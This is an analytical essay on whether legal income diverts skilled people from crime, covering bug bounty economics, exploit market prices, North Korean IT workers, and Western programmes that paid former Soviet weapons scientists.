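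These occasional participants seem the easiest people to divert, since they already earn legal money and have little invested in crime. Their diversion is also the hardest to demonstrate, because if someone took one shady job a year instead of two, the change would not appear in arrest records or forum counts. And each of them does so little that it might take hundreds to match the harm one committed ransomware programmer causes.

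More freelance work would not necessarily keep programmers in poor regions away from crime, because criminals also hire on the legal market. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues cite a study of Freelancer, a large online hiring platform, that classified only 66% of the jobs posted there as legitimate. The rest included sending spam and defeating websites' security checks. The figure is more than 15 years old, and platforms have probably improved. Still, a platform that brings these programmers honest clients can also bring them dishonest ones, so diverting them from crime depends on screening clients as well as on the amount of work.

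### When legal pay goes to the state

Well-paid jobs for North Korean technology workers can fund harm instead of preventing it. According to a May 2022 advisory from the US State Department, Treasury and FBI, North Korea has sent thousands of these workers to earn money from foreign companies, usually by hiding their nationality. Some earn more than $300,000 a year. The government takes up to 90% of its overseas workers' wages and uses the income to help pay for its weapons programmes.

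The programming itself may be legitimate, and a company that hires such a worker under a false name may get good software. But the hiring breaks sanctions. The usual economic reasoning also fails, because the worker neither chooses the job freely nor keeps most of the pay. If the government takes 90%, a raise of $20,000 gives the worker $2,000 and the state $18,000. Higher pay would attract more of these workers without making any of them less useful to the government, which can also order them to steal data or help its hackers.

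North Korea's place in the index points to the same difficulty. The country ranks seventh and has the third-highest score for attacks and extortion, even though the survey asked about profit-driven offenders and excluded state-based ones. A country where almost nobody has free access to the internet is unlikely to have many independent ransomware gangs, so the experts were probably rating people who steal for the government. Legal work cannot compete for these people unless they first escape from the government that employs them.

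A bug bounty or any other scheme that pays strangers online therefore has to check who they are. An honest programmer in a poor country who has no bank account that a foreign company recognises looks much like a North Korean using a borrowed identity, so strict checks will exclude some of the people who, according to the theory, are most worth reaching.

The problem is different in China, where researchers keep the money they earn but the state learns about the flaws they find. Under rules that took effect in September 2021, companies that supply network products in China must report a security flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. Researchers may tell a foreign manufacturer about a flaw in its own product, but they may not pass undisclosed flaws to other foreign organisations.

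Suppose a Chinese researcher finds a flaw in a router and reports it to the manufacturer for a reward instead of selling it to criminals. The reward has diverted the researcher from crime, and if the manufacturer repairs the flaw quickly, everyone is safer. But the repair may take weeks, and the ministry learns about the flaw within two days. If the ministry tells an intelligence agency, the agency can break into any router that hasn't been repaired. Whether the reward reduces total harm therefore depends on how fast the manufacturer repairs the flaw and what the government does in the meantime.

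## Bug bounties and whether they draw attackers away

The router example assumed that a reward changes what a researcher does with a flaw. Bounties are a good way to examine that assumption, because a hacker who has found a flaw can sell it to at least one buyer with a published price. In *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, Zhou and Hui (2026) built a mathematical model of how hackers choose what to do with a flaw. The same two economists wrote *The Economics of Hacking*, the review that adapted Becker's model to computer crime.

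### A contest to find one flaw

The model has one company, one undiscovered flaw in its system and a fixed number of hackers. The company decides whether to offer a bounty and announces the reward, r. Then the company's staff and the hackers search at the same time, and only the first to find the flaw can act on it. If the staff win, they repair it. A hacker who wins can report it for r or misuse it. Misuse costs the company λ (lambda) and is worth v to the hacker, where v varies from person to person.

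Each searcher's chance of winning is their share of the total effort:

p = x / X

Here x is the searcher's own effort and X is everybody's effort added together, plus a constant for the possibility that nobody finds the flaw. Effort costs a hacker c per unit. Without a bounty, a hacker can therefore expect to gain

v · x/X − c · x

The first unit of effort costs c and raises the chance of winning by about 1/X, which is worth v/X to the hacker. Searching is therefore worthwhile only if v is greater than c · X. The threshold τ (tau) is the value of c · X when everyone has settled on their best level of effort. Hackers whose v is above τ search for the flaw and misuse it if they win, while the others don't search.

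With a bounty, a hacker who plans to report expects r · x/X − c · x, and one who plans to misuse the flaw expects v · x/X − c · x. The effort and the chance of winning are the same in both cases, so they cancel out. The hacker reports whenever

r ≥ v

In Zhou and Hui's model, v includes the legal risk of misuse, so the model applies Becker's comparison to a single flaw. Suppose τ is $5,000, the reward is $20,000 and an attack would cost the company $200,000. Three hackers who value misuse differently would behave as follows.

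| Value of misuse (v) | Without a bounty | With a $20,000 bounty | Effect of the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Does not search | Searches and reports | Another honest searcher, but no diversion |
| $10,000 | Searches and attacks | Searches and reports | Diversion |
| $100,000 | Searches and attacks | Searches and attacks | No change of side |

Only the hacker who would make $10,000 from an attack takes the bounty instead. Both parties gain, because the hacker gets $20,000 rather than $10,000 and the company pays $20,000 rather than losing $200,000. Zhou and Hui call this attack diversion.

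By joining the search, the $1,000 hacker also makes the $100,000 hacker less likely to find the flaw first. Zhou and Hui call this protection delegation, because outsiders take over part of the company's work. A bounty could prevent many attacks this way even if it persuaded no attacker to stop.

### Why one reward cannot divert everyone

The $100,000 hacker would also report the flaw if the reward were $100,000, which is only half of what an attack would cost the company. But the company has to offer the same reward to everyone. Suppose that in one year hackers of the first kind find 50 flaws, hackers of the second kind find ten and a hacker of the third kind finds one. At $20,000 a flaw, the company pays $1.2 million in rewards and suffers one attack. At $100,000, it pays $6.1 million and suffers none. It has spent an extra $4.9 million to avoid a loss of $200,000, and the higher reward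 would probably also attract more searchers.

Zhou and Hui give a simple condition that guarantees a bounty will benefit the company: λ times the share of hackers it hopes to divert must be at least v. The share is counted among all hackers who value misuse as much as those hackers do or less. With one hacker who values misuse at $1,000 and one who values it at $10,000, the share is a half and the result is $100,000, well above $10,000. With 30 of the $1,000 hackers, the result drops to about $6,500, and a benefit is no longer guaranteed. The bounty could still pay if outsiders were much better than the company's staff at finding flaws. But a large number of harmless enthusiasts can make it too expensive to offer a reward that would divert attackers.

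A company can partly avoid this problem by paying more for work that casual searchers can't do. Under Apple's 2019 rules, a report without a working exploit earned at most half the maximum reward.

In the model, companies also tend to set rewards too low for society, because they ignore the benefits to hackers. A government could subsidise the rewards, but the company might then search less for flaws itself. Zhou and Hui therefore favour subsidies where companies are bad at finding their own flaws, and data-breach fines where they are good at it. The European Union has sponsored bounties for some open-source software since 2017.

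### Why the remaining attackers may try harder

A bounty makes it harder for the $100,000 hacker to find the flaw first, because more honest hackers are now searching. But it also gives the company less reason to search, because some of its former attackers now report what they find, and this makes the flaw easier for that hacker to get.

Zhou and Hui give an example with two attackers who value misuse at $210,000, 20 hackers who value it at $150,000 and will report for that amount, and a varying number of harmless hackers. With few harmless hackers, the two attackers search harder than they would without a bounty, but their effort falls as more harmless hackers join. Even when the attackers search harder, the overall risk of misuse falls because there are fewer attackers and the company still searches enough itself.

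The result depends on v staying the same, but honest searching may push up black-market prices, as HackerOne's founder argued. If the black-market price of a flaw rose from $10,000 to $25,000, the $20,000 bounty would no longer divert the middle hacker.

Legal protection can have a similar side effect. Some companies promise not to sue anyone who tests their systems within the rules, which is called a safe harbour. Hackers have reason to want one, since the drone maker DJI once threatened legal action against a hacker trying to report a flaw through its bounty programme. In the model, a safe harbour encourages honest searching. It can also lower the reward needed to divert an attacker, as long as people who misuse a flaw still face legal risk for having searched. But if attackers can claim the same protection, they search more too, and the company may end up worse off. One remedy is to protect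 only testers who identify themselves. Amazon, for instance, asks testers to include their account details in the traffic they send. That probably puts off hackers with something to hide, and they are the most important people for a diversion scheme to reach.

### What the model assumes

Zhou and Hui assume that anyone who is paid enough will report. Diversion follows from that assumption, so their model doesn't test whether bounties divert attackers. A hacker who distrusts the company, wants revenge on it or has no way to receive the money may not report even when r is greater than v. Zhou and Hui also assume that a hacker either reports a flaw or misuses it, although a real hacker could sell it to a criminal, wait a month and then claim the bounty.

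Replacement can't happen in the model either, because the number of hackers is fixed. This assumption is fairly reasonable for a single flaw, because nobody can use the flaw once a company has repaired it. When a programmer leaves a criminal group for a job, however, somebody else can take the vacant place. Bounties therefore have an advantage over jobs as a way to reduce crime. That advantage is smaller when criminals have more flaws to use instead, which the model can't show because it includes only one.

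### What happened when Google paid more

In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010. It was the first substantial change since 2013, and rewards for the least important services stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's internal data to compare the 18 months before the change with the six months after. Excluding flaws found through grants and special events, it counts 957 distinct security flaws that Google had confirmed, from 487 researchers.

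After the change, the programme received about 13 more bugs a month, up roughly a third from about 37. The average payment per bug rose about 170%. The overall elasticity was 0.206, so doubling the average payment would bring in about 20% more bugs.

| Bugs | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 0.206 | 0.088 to 0.451 |
| Top tier (the most sensitive services) | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
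| Reports of exceptional merit | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| High or critical severity | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
| All bugs in two Google programmes with unchanged rewards | 0.142 | −0.698 to 1.803 |

The top-tier figure is striking, but it comes from a very small base. Google received six such bugs in the 18 months before the change (0.33 a month) and 20 in the six months after it, while the average payment for them rose by 124%. If hackers had found just three more before the change, the elasticity would have been about 4.6. The increase is hard to dismiss as luck, but another rise in payments of that size might not multiply top-tier reports by ten again.

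The overall increase in bugs is less certain. Google launched a separate bounty programme for its cloud services in October 2024, which brought extra publicity. When Wang and colleagues removed all cloud bugs, the overall increase disappeared, although the increase in top-tier bugs remained. A large grant to leading researchers that December may also have drawn them away from the main programme. The average payment rose by 76% in the two programmes where Google had not changed its rewards, so payments per bug can change a lot for reasons other than a change in rewards.

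Two groups supplied the additional top-tier bugs. People who had reported to Google before the change found fewer bugs in total afterwards but more in the top tier, so they seem to have shifted their effort to bugs that paid more. The rest came from newcomers. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of them found unusually many bugs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the higher rewards may have attracted more experienced people, made newcomers work harder or drawn skilled hackers from other companies' programmes.

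Google's data don't show what any of the newcomers did before. A former criminal, a student and someone who used to report flaws to Microsoft would all look the same in the data. The study is good evidence that skilled hackers respond to money, which is the first of the four conditions, but no evidence that anyone gave up crime.

### Evidence from HackerOne

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, reached a similar overall figure from a different source. They used HackerOne's records of more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020 to estimate how the number of reports varied with the size of the bounty. The elasticity for a typical programme was between 0.1 and 0.2. They think this is probably too low, because they could not adjust for how serious the flaws were. Ng worked for HackerOne, which can use the result to assure small companies that they don't need to pay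 much.

Sridhar and Ng conclude that hackers mostly want experience, reputation or the satisfaction of helping. But the platform's managers told them that new hackers barely respond to price, while the best ones respond more. This fits the contrast between Google's overall and top-tier figures, and is what one would expect if most hackers were part-timers who treat a bounty as a bonus. Full-time students made up 27% of the hackers.

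The elasticity of reports with respect to rewards is a poor guide to how many attackers a bounty diverts. Suppose a programme receives 1,000 reports a year, and doubling the reward persuades ten attackers to report one flaw each instead of using it. Reports rise by only 1%, an elasticity of 0.01, yet the programme may have prevented ten serious attacks. Another company could have a high elasticity without diverting any attackers if its extra reports came from hackers who used to report to its competitors.

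Hackers do move between legal programmes. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) and found that new ones attracted researchers at the expense of older ones. Flaws become harder to find as a programme ages, and the reward for the next one doesn't rise enough to compensate. Sridhar and Ng, using more data and a method designed to separate cause from effect, found that new programmes had no significant effect on reports to existing ones. Even if they are right, a large rise in one company's rewards could draw hackers away from its rivals. Google's was the only such rise among the large programmes at the time that Wang and colleagues knew of.

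### What other buyers pay

Comparisons of bounty and broker prices often treat different products as if they were the same. Casey Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, distinguishes four products, each with its own price: a defect, a technique for exploiting it, a chain of techniques that work together, and lasting access to a target. Many bounties pay for evidence of a defect, while a broker typically wants a complete chain and also pays the seller to keep it secret.

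The evidence also varies in quality. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) treats leaked invoices and government disclosures as much stronger evidence than advertisements on criminal forums or brokers' price lists, which it labels "offer only". One better-documented price is the $900,000 that the company Azimuth reportedly received for its work on an iPhone in the San Bernardino case.

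The largest public offers are for attacks that take over a phone without its owner doing anything. In 2026 the broker Crowdfense offered up to $7 million for such an attack on an iPhone and up to $5 million for one on an Android phone, according to ForkLog. As of 2022, Google's record bounty was $605,000, about an eighth of Crowdfense's Android offer, for a chain of five Android flaws. In September 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero advertised up to $20 million and said its end user was a country outside NATO (Paganini, 2023, *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*). Operation Zero's chief executive said that competitors probably paid more than their public lists suggested, according to SecurityWeek.

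Few hackers will ever earn sums like these. Brokers want only certain kinds of attack, and Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, which surveyed public price lists in early 2026, found much lower prices for flaws in edge devices, which connect an organisation's network to the internet. Sellers may also receive less than the advertised amount. Peter Williams, the Trenchant executive, received only about a third of the maximum in his contracts with a Russian broker.

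The best figures for the criminal market are old, covering 2010 to 2017. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) describes a Russian forum that Luca Allodi took about six months to enter under a false identity. Exploits there cost from $150 to $8,000, with a median of about $2,000. Most of Google's bounties for flaws in its Chrome browser were $1,000 or less, according to an earlier study that Allodi cites. A company that raised its bounties to $2,000 could still pay less than a criminal seller earns, because the seller can sell the same exploit to many customers. Five sales at $2,000 bring in $10,000, while a bounty pays only once.

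Nearly all the exploits in Allodi's study also used flaws that were already public. Bounties pay for new flaws, so these sellers could not have sold their exploits to Google, however large the bounty. To earn one, they would have had to do different and probably harder work. A job in security testing might suit them better, because testers often check whether a client is still exposed to known flaws.

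A more recent advertisement shows that asking prices can be unreliable. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) records an April 2026 listing for an exploit said to take over iPhones, priced at $17,000 for exclusive rights or $900 to $3,000 for non-exclusive rights. If the exploit worked as described, a broker might pay 400 times as much. The seller was probably either lying or unable to deal with a broker.

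| Market | Product | Price | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google bounty, from July 2024 | Most serious flaw in a top-tier service | Up to $101,010 | Published maximum |
| Google bounty, 2022 | Chain of five Android flaws | $605,000 | Payment |
| Crowdfense, 2026 | Takeover of an Android phone | Up to $5 million | Offer |
| Crowdfense, 2026 | Takeover of an iPhone | Up to $7 million | Offer |
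| Operation Zero, 2023 | Top attacks on iPhones or Android phones | Up to $20 million | Offer |
| Russian criminal forum, 2010–2017 | Exploit, usually for a known flaw | $150 to $8,000 | Asking price |
| Criminal listing, April 2026 | Claimed iPhone takeover | $17,000, exclusive | Asking price |

In terms of Zhou and Hui's model, a modest bounty may exceed v for most ordinary flaws, but for the best phone attacks v is far above any reward that manufacturers have been willing to pay. The buyers of those attacks are mainly governments and their suppliers, so a bounty would mostly compete with brokers rather than criminal gangs. It could still prevent some crime, because the attacks don't always stay with the first buyer. CyberScoop reported that Google investigated a set of iPhone attacks that had reached several hacking groups, and said their spread suggested an active market for "second hand"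 zero-day exploits.

### The proposal to outbid everyone

If price is the problem, one answer is to outbid attackers. Dan Geer, a security expert, proposed at the 2014 Black Hat conference that the government buy all flaws at six-figure prices and give them to the software makers to fix. Geer accepted that this would work only if flaws were scarce. Suppose attackers know of ten flaws in a program that contains 10,000, and the government buys 500 at random. On average, the purchase would include only 0.5 of the attackers' ten flaws. If the program contained 1,000 flaws, it would include five.

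Paying $100,000 for each of the 50,000 valid reports in Sridhar and Ng's data would also have cost $5 billion, while HackerOne had paid out only $100 million in total by May 2020. Most of the extra money would have gone to people who were already reporting flaws for a few hundred dollars.

Katie Moussouris, then HackerOne's chief policy officer, raised a different objection in the company's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*. If developers and testers could earn more by selling a couple of flaws a year than from their salaries, they would quit to hunt for flaws, and nobody would be left to fix them. Defenders therefore face a price ceiling that attackers don't. In her view, brokers' high prices haven't emptied software companies because much of that trade is secret, sellers can't talk about their discoveries, and some refuse to sell to certain buyers at any price.

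The objection that large bounties would tempt developers to resign applies most to Geer's plan to pay six figures for every flaw, even the easily found ones in immature software. It is weaker when high rewards are limited to a few rare flaws. Google received only 20 top-tier bugs in the six months after it set its current top reward of just over $100,000, too few to draw many developers away from their jobs. So rewards for the most dangerous flaws could be higher, though probably not as high as $7 million.

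With funding from Facebook, Moussouris and researchers at MIT and Harvard simulated the market for software flaws to look for something more effective than raising prices. They concluded that better tools for finding flaws would reduce attackers' stock of them more efficiently than hiring or paying more people, especially in mature software. How often defenders find the same flaws as attackers matters more than how many they find in total. If that is correct, money spent on tools could prevent more attacks than the same money spent on higher bounties, even if it diverted no one from crime.

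### Looking for former offenders

No known study has counted the bounty hunters who used to commit computer crimes, or followed offenders to see whether a bounty programme changed what they did. A few people with hacking convictions have later earned good money from bounties. These cases show that offenders can switch to bounty work, but they might have stopped offending anyway as they grew older or after going to prison.

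Some indirect evidence suggests that bounty hunters consider what criminals would pay. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who paid out more than $10 million in bounties, doubts the usual claim that bounty hunters would never commit a crime. If he is right, companies whose flaws are easy to turn into cash should receive fewer reports. Sridhar and Ng estimate that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies outside the sectors they singled out, and retailers about 1.4 fewer. The median programme received four. But they say these differences fall short of the usual 5% threshold for significance, and that banks may have better security and so fewer flaws to find. Even if hackers do hold back some flaws in banks, they may not sell them to criminals.

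Zhou and Hui also quote a 2021 press account of people moving the other way, which says that researchers frustrated with bounty programmes have published flaws openly or sold them to brokers. This suggests that the condition r ≥ v describes some real decisions, and that a company can push honest hackers towards other buyers by paying too little or treating them badly. Keeping them in legal work may be a more realistic aim than converting committed criminals, but success would not show up in a count of former offenders.

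Researchers could look for conversion more directly by extending the username matching that Paquet-Clouston and colleagues used on forums to the public profiles on bounty platforms. If people who had sold exploits on criminal forums began to report flaws and stopped selling soon after a large rise in rewards, that would be fairly strong evidence of diversion. The matching would still miss anyone who changed their username when they switched, as careful offenders have good reason to do.

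### More reports or fewer attacks

A bug report prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have used that flaw and the company fixes it in time. The median time to resolve a flaw in Sridhar and Ng's data was 52 days, during which anyone else who had found it could still use it. Google can fix its own web services without users doing anything, but a fix to office software protects only the people who install it.

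Publishing a repaired flaw can help criminals attack people who haven't installed the fix. On the forum Allodi studied, half of the new exploits sold individually appeared within 75 days of the flaw's public disclosure, and sellers were getting faster every year. A bounty that makes a secret flaw public may therefore shift some of the harm from a few carefully chosen targets to a larger number of users who haven't updated.

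Higher black-market prices, however, might be partly a good thing. Allodi found that exploits in more expensive packages were less likely to appear in large-scale attacks. If honest bug hunting raises black-market prices, the remaining sellers earn more, but some of their customers may no longer be able to afford the attack. The finding is a correlation across 78 exploits, so it can't show which effect is larger.

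Zhou and Hui cite a comparison of actual breaches. Companies with bounty programmes had nine major data breaches in 2019 and eight during the Covid-19 pandemic, while the number at companies without them rose from 71 to 97. If breaches had risen at the same rate at companies with programmes, they would have had about 12, so the programmes appear to have prevented about four. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Companies that offer bounties also tend to be large technology firms with strong security teams, which may have coped better with the sudden move to home working.

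A company could run a better test by choosing products at random for higher rewards and counting the attacks that exploited previously unknown flaws in each product. A fall in attacks would show that the higher rewards had improved security. To show that attacks fell because the rewards drew attackers away, researchers would also need to know whether the people who reported the flaws would otherwise have used or sold them.

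## Whether pay keeps experts away from weapons work and terrorism

A weapons scientist's knowledge can stay dangerous for decades, whereas a software flaw is of little use to attackers once users have installed the repair. When the Soviet Union collapsed at the end of 1991, many of its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons experts lost much of their income. Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to states such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea, so they paid the experts to do civilian research instead. By 2008 the United States alone had spent more than $1.2 billion on keeping this expertise from spreading, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*.

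### What the programmes paid for

State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a 2004 lecture by the security analyst Deborah Yarsike Ball. Igor Domaradskij, a former director at the Soviet biological weapons institute in Obolensk, wrote in his memoir that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts the episode and reports that about 300 scientists from the Soviet germ-weapons organisation emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knows how many went to countries that wanted such weapons.

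One of the largest programmes was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded in 1992. Teams of scientists competed for grants to do non-military research, and each team had to include some weapons researchers. According to *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008), the centre had funded 2,578 projects involving 69,218 people by December 2007, at a cost of $785.2 million. That averages about $11,300 per participant, including any spending on equipment.

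The US Department of Energy started a separate programme, the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP), in 1994. According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), IPP topped up scientists' salaries in the short term with payments straight into their personal bank accounts. In the long term, it was meant to create private-sector jobs for them, usually with an American company as a partner.

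IPP supplemented salaries rather than replacing them, so a physicist could in principle work on Russian warheads and receive American money in the same month. This was consistent with the programme's aim, which was to stop sales to other states. But a scientist with a grant could still respond to an approach from Iran, much as a salaried programmer can still write malware in the evening. A National Academies assessment of the ISTC pointed out that hostile governments can get information from scientists on trips abroad or over the internet. It also said that one or two spies could do serious damage and that the centre could not stop determined espionage by itself.

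### What Russian scientists said they would do

The main evidence that Western grants worked is a survey reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005). A Russian polling firm interviewed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes between November 2002 and January 2003. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The figure was 12% among scientists who had received a Western grant and 25% among those who had not.

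The two groups may have differed before anyone received a grant. A scientist with friends at American universities was probably more likely to win Western money and less likely to want to move to North Korea. Ball and Gerber dealt with this partly by drawing names from the ISTC's lists of successful and rejected applicants and adding a random selection of scientists who had never applied. Rejected applicants are a better comparison than scientists who never applied because they had also sought Western money. But only 12% of the sample, about 72 people, had applied for a Western grant without ever receiving one, and the 25% figure combines them with scientists who had never applied. A separate figure for them would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

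Ball and Gerber also weighted the answers, because they had deliberately interviewed more ISTC applicants than a random sample would contain. The weights make the overall result more representative, but they don't remove differences between grant winners and other scientists. Older scientists, women and people in or near Moscow were also less willing to go.

*Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a 2005 conference abstract on the same survey, reports that Russian grants did not reduce willingness. This is some evidence against the idea that good scientists both win grants and prefer to stay at home, because Russian grants should then have shown the same effect as Western ones. However, Russian grants tended to be fairly small, and Western ones also brought foreign contacts and the hope of more, so the survey can't show whether scientists responded to the amount of money or to the connection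 with the West.

A bigger problem is that the question was hypothetical. Nobody had offered the scientists a job, and someone who would consider working in Iran might have had a university post in mind. The interviewers also said that the interviews were meant to evaluate Western programmes. This gave grant holders a reason to suggest that the grants were working, and scientists without grants a reason to suggest that the danger remained. Both incentives would widen the gap between 12% and 25%.

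The survey also missed people who had already left. Interviewers had to replace 130 of the scientists they had picked because they were working abroad or somewhere else far away. Those abroad may have included scientists in Iran as well as in the United States.

The survey also missed the most dangerous experts. The ministry in charge of nuclear weapons refused access to its institutes, so the 602 scientists worked at open institutes that did both civilian and military research. Ball and Gerber later surveyed 600 people at 11 closed biological institutes, but had to use the institutes' own employees as interviewers. Few scientists would tell a colleague that they might work for North Korea, and Gerber and Ball left those answers out of their 2008 analysis of scientists' attitudes. Within the open institutes, scientists who had done weapons research were neither more nor less willing to go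 than those who hadn't, which gives slight support for applying the result to the closed ones.

### What a $500 grant did

A study of a private programme gives much stronger evidence about cause and effect. In 1993 a foundation set up by the financier George Soros paid $500 each, about a year's salary, to more than 26,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union. To qualify, a scientist needed three articles in approved journals since 1988 and an income of no more than $1,000 in 1992. Everyone who qualified and applied received the money.

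Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, used the publication rule to compare scientists who were otherwise very similar. Suppose two physicists each published two articles in 1992, but one had published a third in 1988 and the other in 1987. Only the first qualified, though a one-year difference in the date of an old article is weak evidence of any other difference between them.

Among scientists just below the cutoff, about 50% were still publishing between 1998 and 2002. Ganguli estimates that a grant raised this by 40 percentage points. Scientists just above the cutoff were only about 15 points more likely to have received a grant than those just below it, so the 40-point estimate is scaled up from a gap of only about 6 points between the two groups. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its exact size is less so. Ganguli (2017), the published version, also concludes that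 the grants kept people in science and had long-lasting effects.

It is surprising that one payment mattered so many years later, because in Brazil the effect of unemployment benefits on crime faded within months, and the men in the Liberian experiment responded most to money they had yet to receive. Ganguli suggests that the grant may have supported scientists until the economy improved and kept them in touch with other researchers. If so, a single payment can have lasting effects when it protects a career from a temporary crisis. The grants kept people in science only outside Moscow, probably because scientists in the capital had other jobs and sources of funding.

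The effect on emigration was less clear. A family could live on $500 for a year, but the money could also buy a scientist a plane ticket. Ganguli found no significant effect across the former Soviet Union, but in Moscow the grants reduced emigration by 32 percentage points among those who stayed in science. A second grant, of $1,000, went to the research teams of scientists whose best articles had appeared in the most cited journals. It seems to have made it easier for the team leaders to leave.

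None of these findings measure weapons work. Ganguli counted people as staying in science if they published at least one article in the period, and as emigrants if an article gave a foreign address. The table shows how different these outcomes can be from the danger that governments worried about.

| What the scientist does | How the study counts it | Weapons risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes from Novosibirsk | Stays in science | Low |
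| Opens a shop and stops publishing | Leaves science | Low |
| Publishes from an American university | Stays in science, emigrates | Low |
| Joins a secret weapons programme abroad and stops publishing | Leaves science | High |
| Publishes from home and sells designs | Stays in science | High |

The grants went to basic researchers, most of whom had probably never worked on a weapon. The study bears on the diversion argument because it shows that skilled people whose pay has collapsed respond strongly to small amounts of legal money, but it can't show that any of them would otherwise have done harm.

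### Who received the money

GAO, the American audit agency, examined whether the Department of Energy's money was reaching people with weapons experience. It found complete payment records for 97 IPP projects with 6,453 paid participants, of whom 3,472 (54%) claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. These participants received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out, or about $2,900 each, while those who did claim experience received about $5,000 each. At least 60% of the people on each project were supposed to have worked on Soviet weapons, but 58 of the 97 projects missed that target. Of all the participants, 972 were born in 1970 or later and were probably too young to have worked on Soviet weapons.

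The accuracy of the 54% figure depends on the scientists' own declarations. The Russian and Ukrainian governments increasingly resisted the requirement to declare a weapons background, so some scientists may not have declared their experience. Others may have exaggerated theirs because the programme was meant for people with weapons experience. The department had little means of checking the declarations. One project listed 27 people in its proposal and eventually paid 152.

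The job figures were no more reliable. The department reported 350 new jobs at one Russian institute, but officials there told the auditors that only 160 people had been employed, mostly part-time. Scientists also said they regularly waited three months to a year for their pay.

The Department of Energy agreed to document scientists' backgrounds better but rejected the recommendation to reassess whether the programme was still necessary, according to Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008). Officials at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which took part in the programme, defended paying people without weapons experience, arguing that older scientists can pass their knowledge on to young colleagues, who may then become a risk too. Ball's survey supports them to some extent, since scientists without weapons experience were just as willing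 to consider going, though most of them would be much less useful to a foreign weapons programme.

The argument about younger scientists can also count against the programme. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes the auditors interviewed said the money helped recruit and keep young researchers, some of whom might otherwise have emigrated to the West. A grant to a physicist who could have had a job in California prevented no harm and may have kept one more person close to weapons knowledge. Bellona (2008) reported that John Dingell, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked whether the programme had "perversely funded a younger generation" of weapons scientists.

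Arnaudo writes in *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* that some of the institutes that received IPP money also supplied technology and expertise for the nuclear power plant Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran. Although this work was for a power plant and not a weapon, it shows that an institute could take American money without giving up its Iranian business.

The audit did not cover the ISTC's own grants, though the centre faced similar criticism. A critic quoted by Lincoln Daily News (2011) said the centre's support for weapons institutes had probably undone any good it did. The centre's head replied that it had created a civilian research community in Russia almost from scratch. Both could be right. Neither critics nor defenders could say how many scientists would have sold their knowledge without the money, and whether the programmes were worth their cost depends on that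 number.

### Engineers among extremists

A scientist who had lost his salary might have considered a foreign offer purely for the money. Members of violent movements are usually motivated by their beliefs as well, so it is less clear that a better job would change what they do.

In *Why are there so many engineers among Islamic radicals?*, Gambetta and Hertog (2009) compiled a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. People with an engineering education were three to four times as common among them as expected from the share of engineers among university students. The list is not a random sample, and nobody knows how many members such groups have. Very few engineers join such groups, even at this higher rate. For example, if one student in 100,000 joined a violent group, three or four engineering students in 100,000 would.

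Gambetta and Hertog think two causes together best explain the pattern. One is relative deprivation, the frustration of people who ended up in a much worse position than their degree led them to expect. The other is a mindset that is more common among engineers and makes this kind of movement appealing.

The first cause suggests that better jobs would help, but jobs are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gambetta and Hertog's working paper *Engineers of Jihad* found that engineers were also overrepresented among graduates in violent Islamist groups in Western countries, where their career prospects should be better. Engineers were almost absent from violent left-wing groups, which attracted social scientists and humanities students instead, according to the later book of the same name. An engineer angry only about unemployment could have joined either kind of group.

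Left-wing terrorist groups had few engineers, even though they also needed people who could build bombs. This is hard to explain if terrorist groups deliberately recruit people with technical skills, another possibility that Good Authority raised in an interview with the two researchers.

### How unemployment can produce more skilled attackers

Most studies find no direct link between a country's economy and how much terrorism it produces. The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita argued in 2005 that the economy could still affect who carries out the attacks. Suppose a group can organise four attacks in a season and has 20 volunteers, two of them graduates. It sends the two graduates and two others. Then unemployment rises, and ten more people volunteer, including four graduates who can't find work. The group can still organise only four attacks, but it now sends a graduate on each.

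Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, in *Economic Conditions and the Quality of Suicide Terrorism*, tested this with data on 157 Palestinians who carried out or attempted suicide attacks on Israeli targets between 2000 and 2006. The theory requires that more people volunteer than a group can use, and an earlier field study had reported that the Islamist group Hamas struggled to choose among its many candidates. About 20% of the attackers had some higher education, compared with 8% of Palestinians overall.

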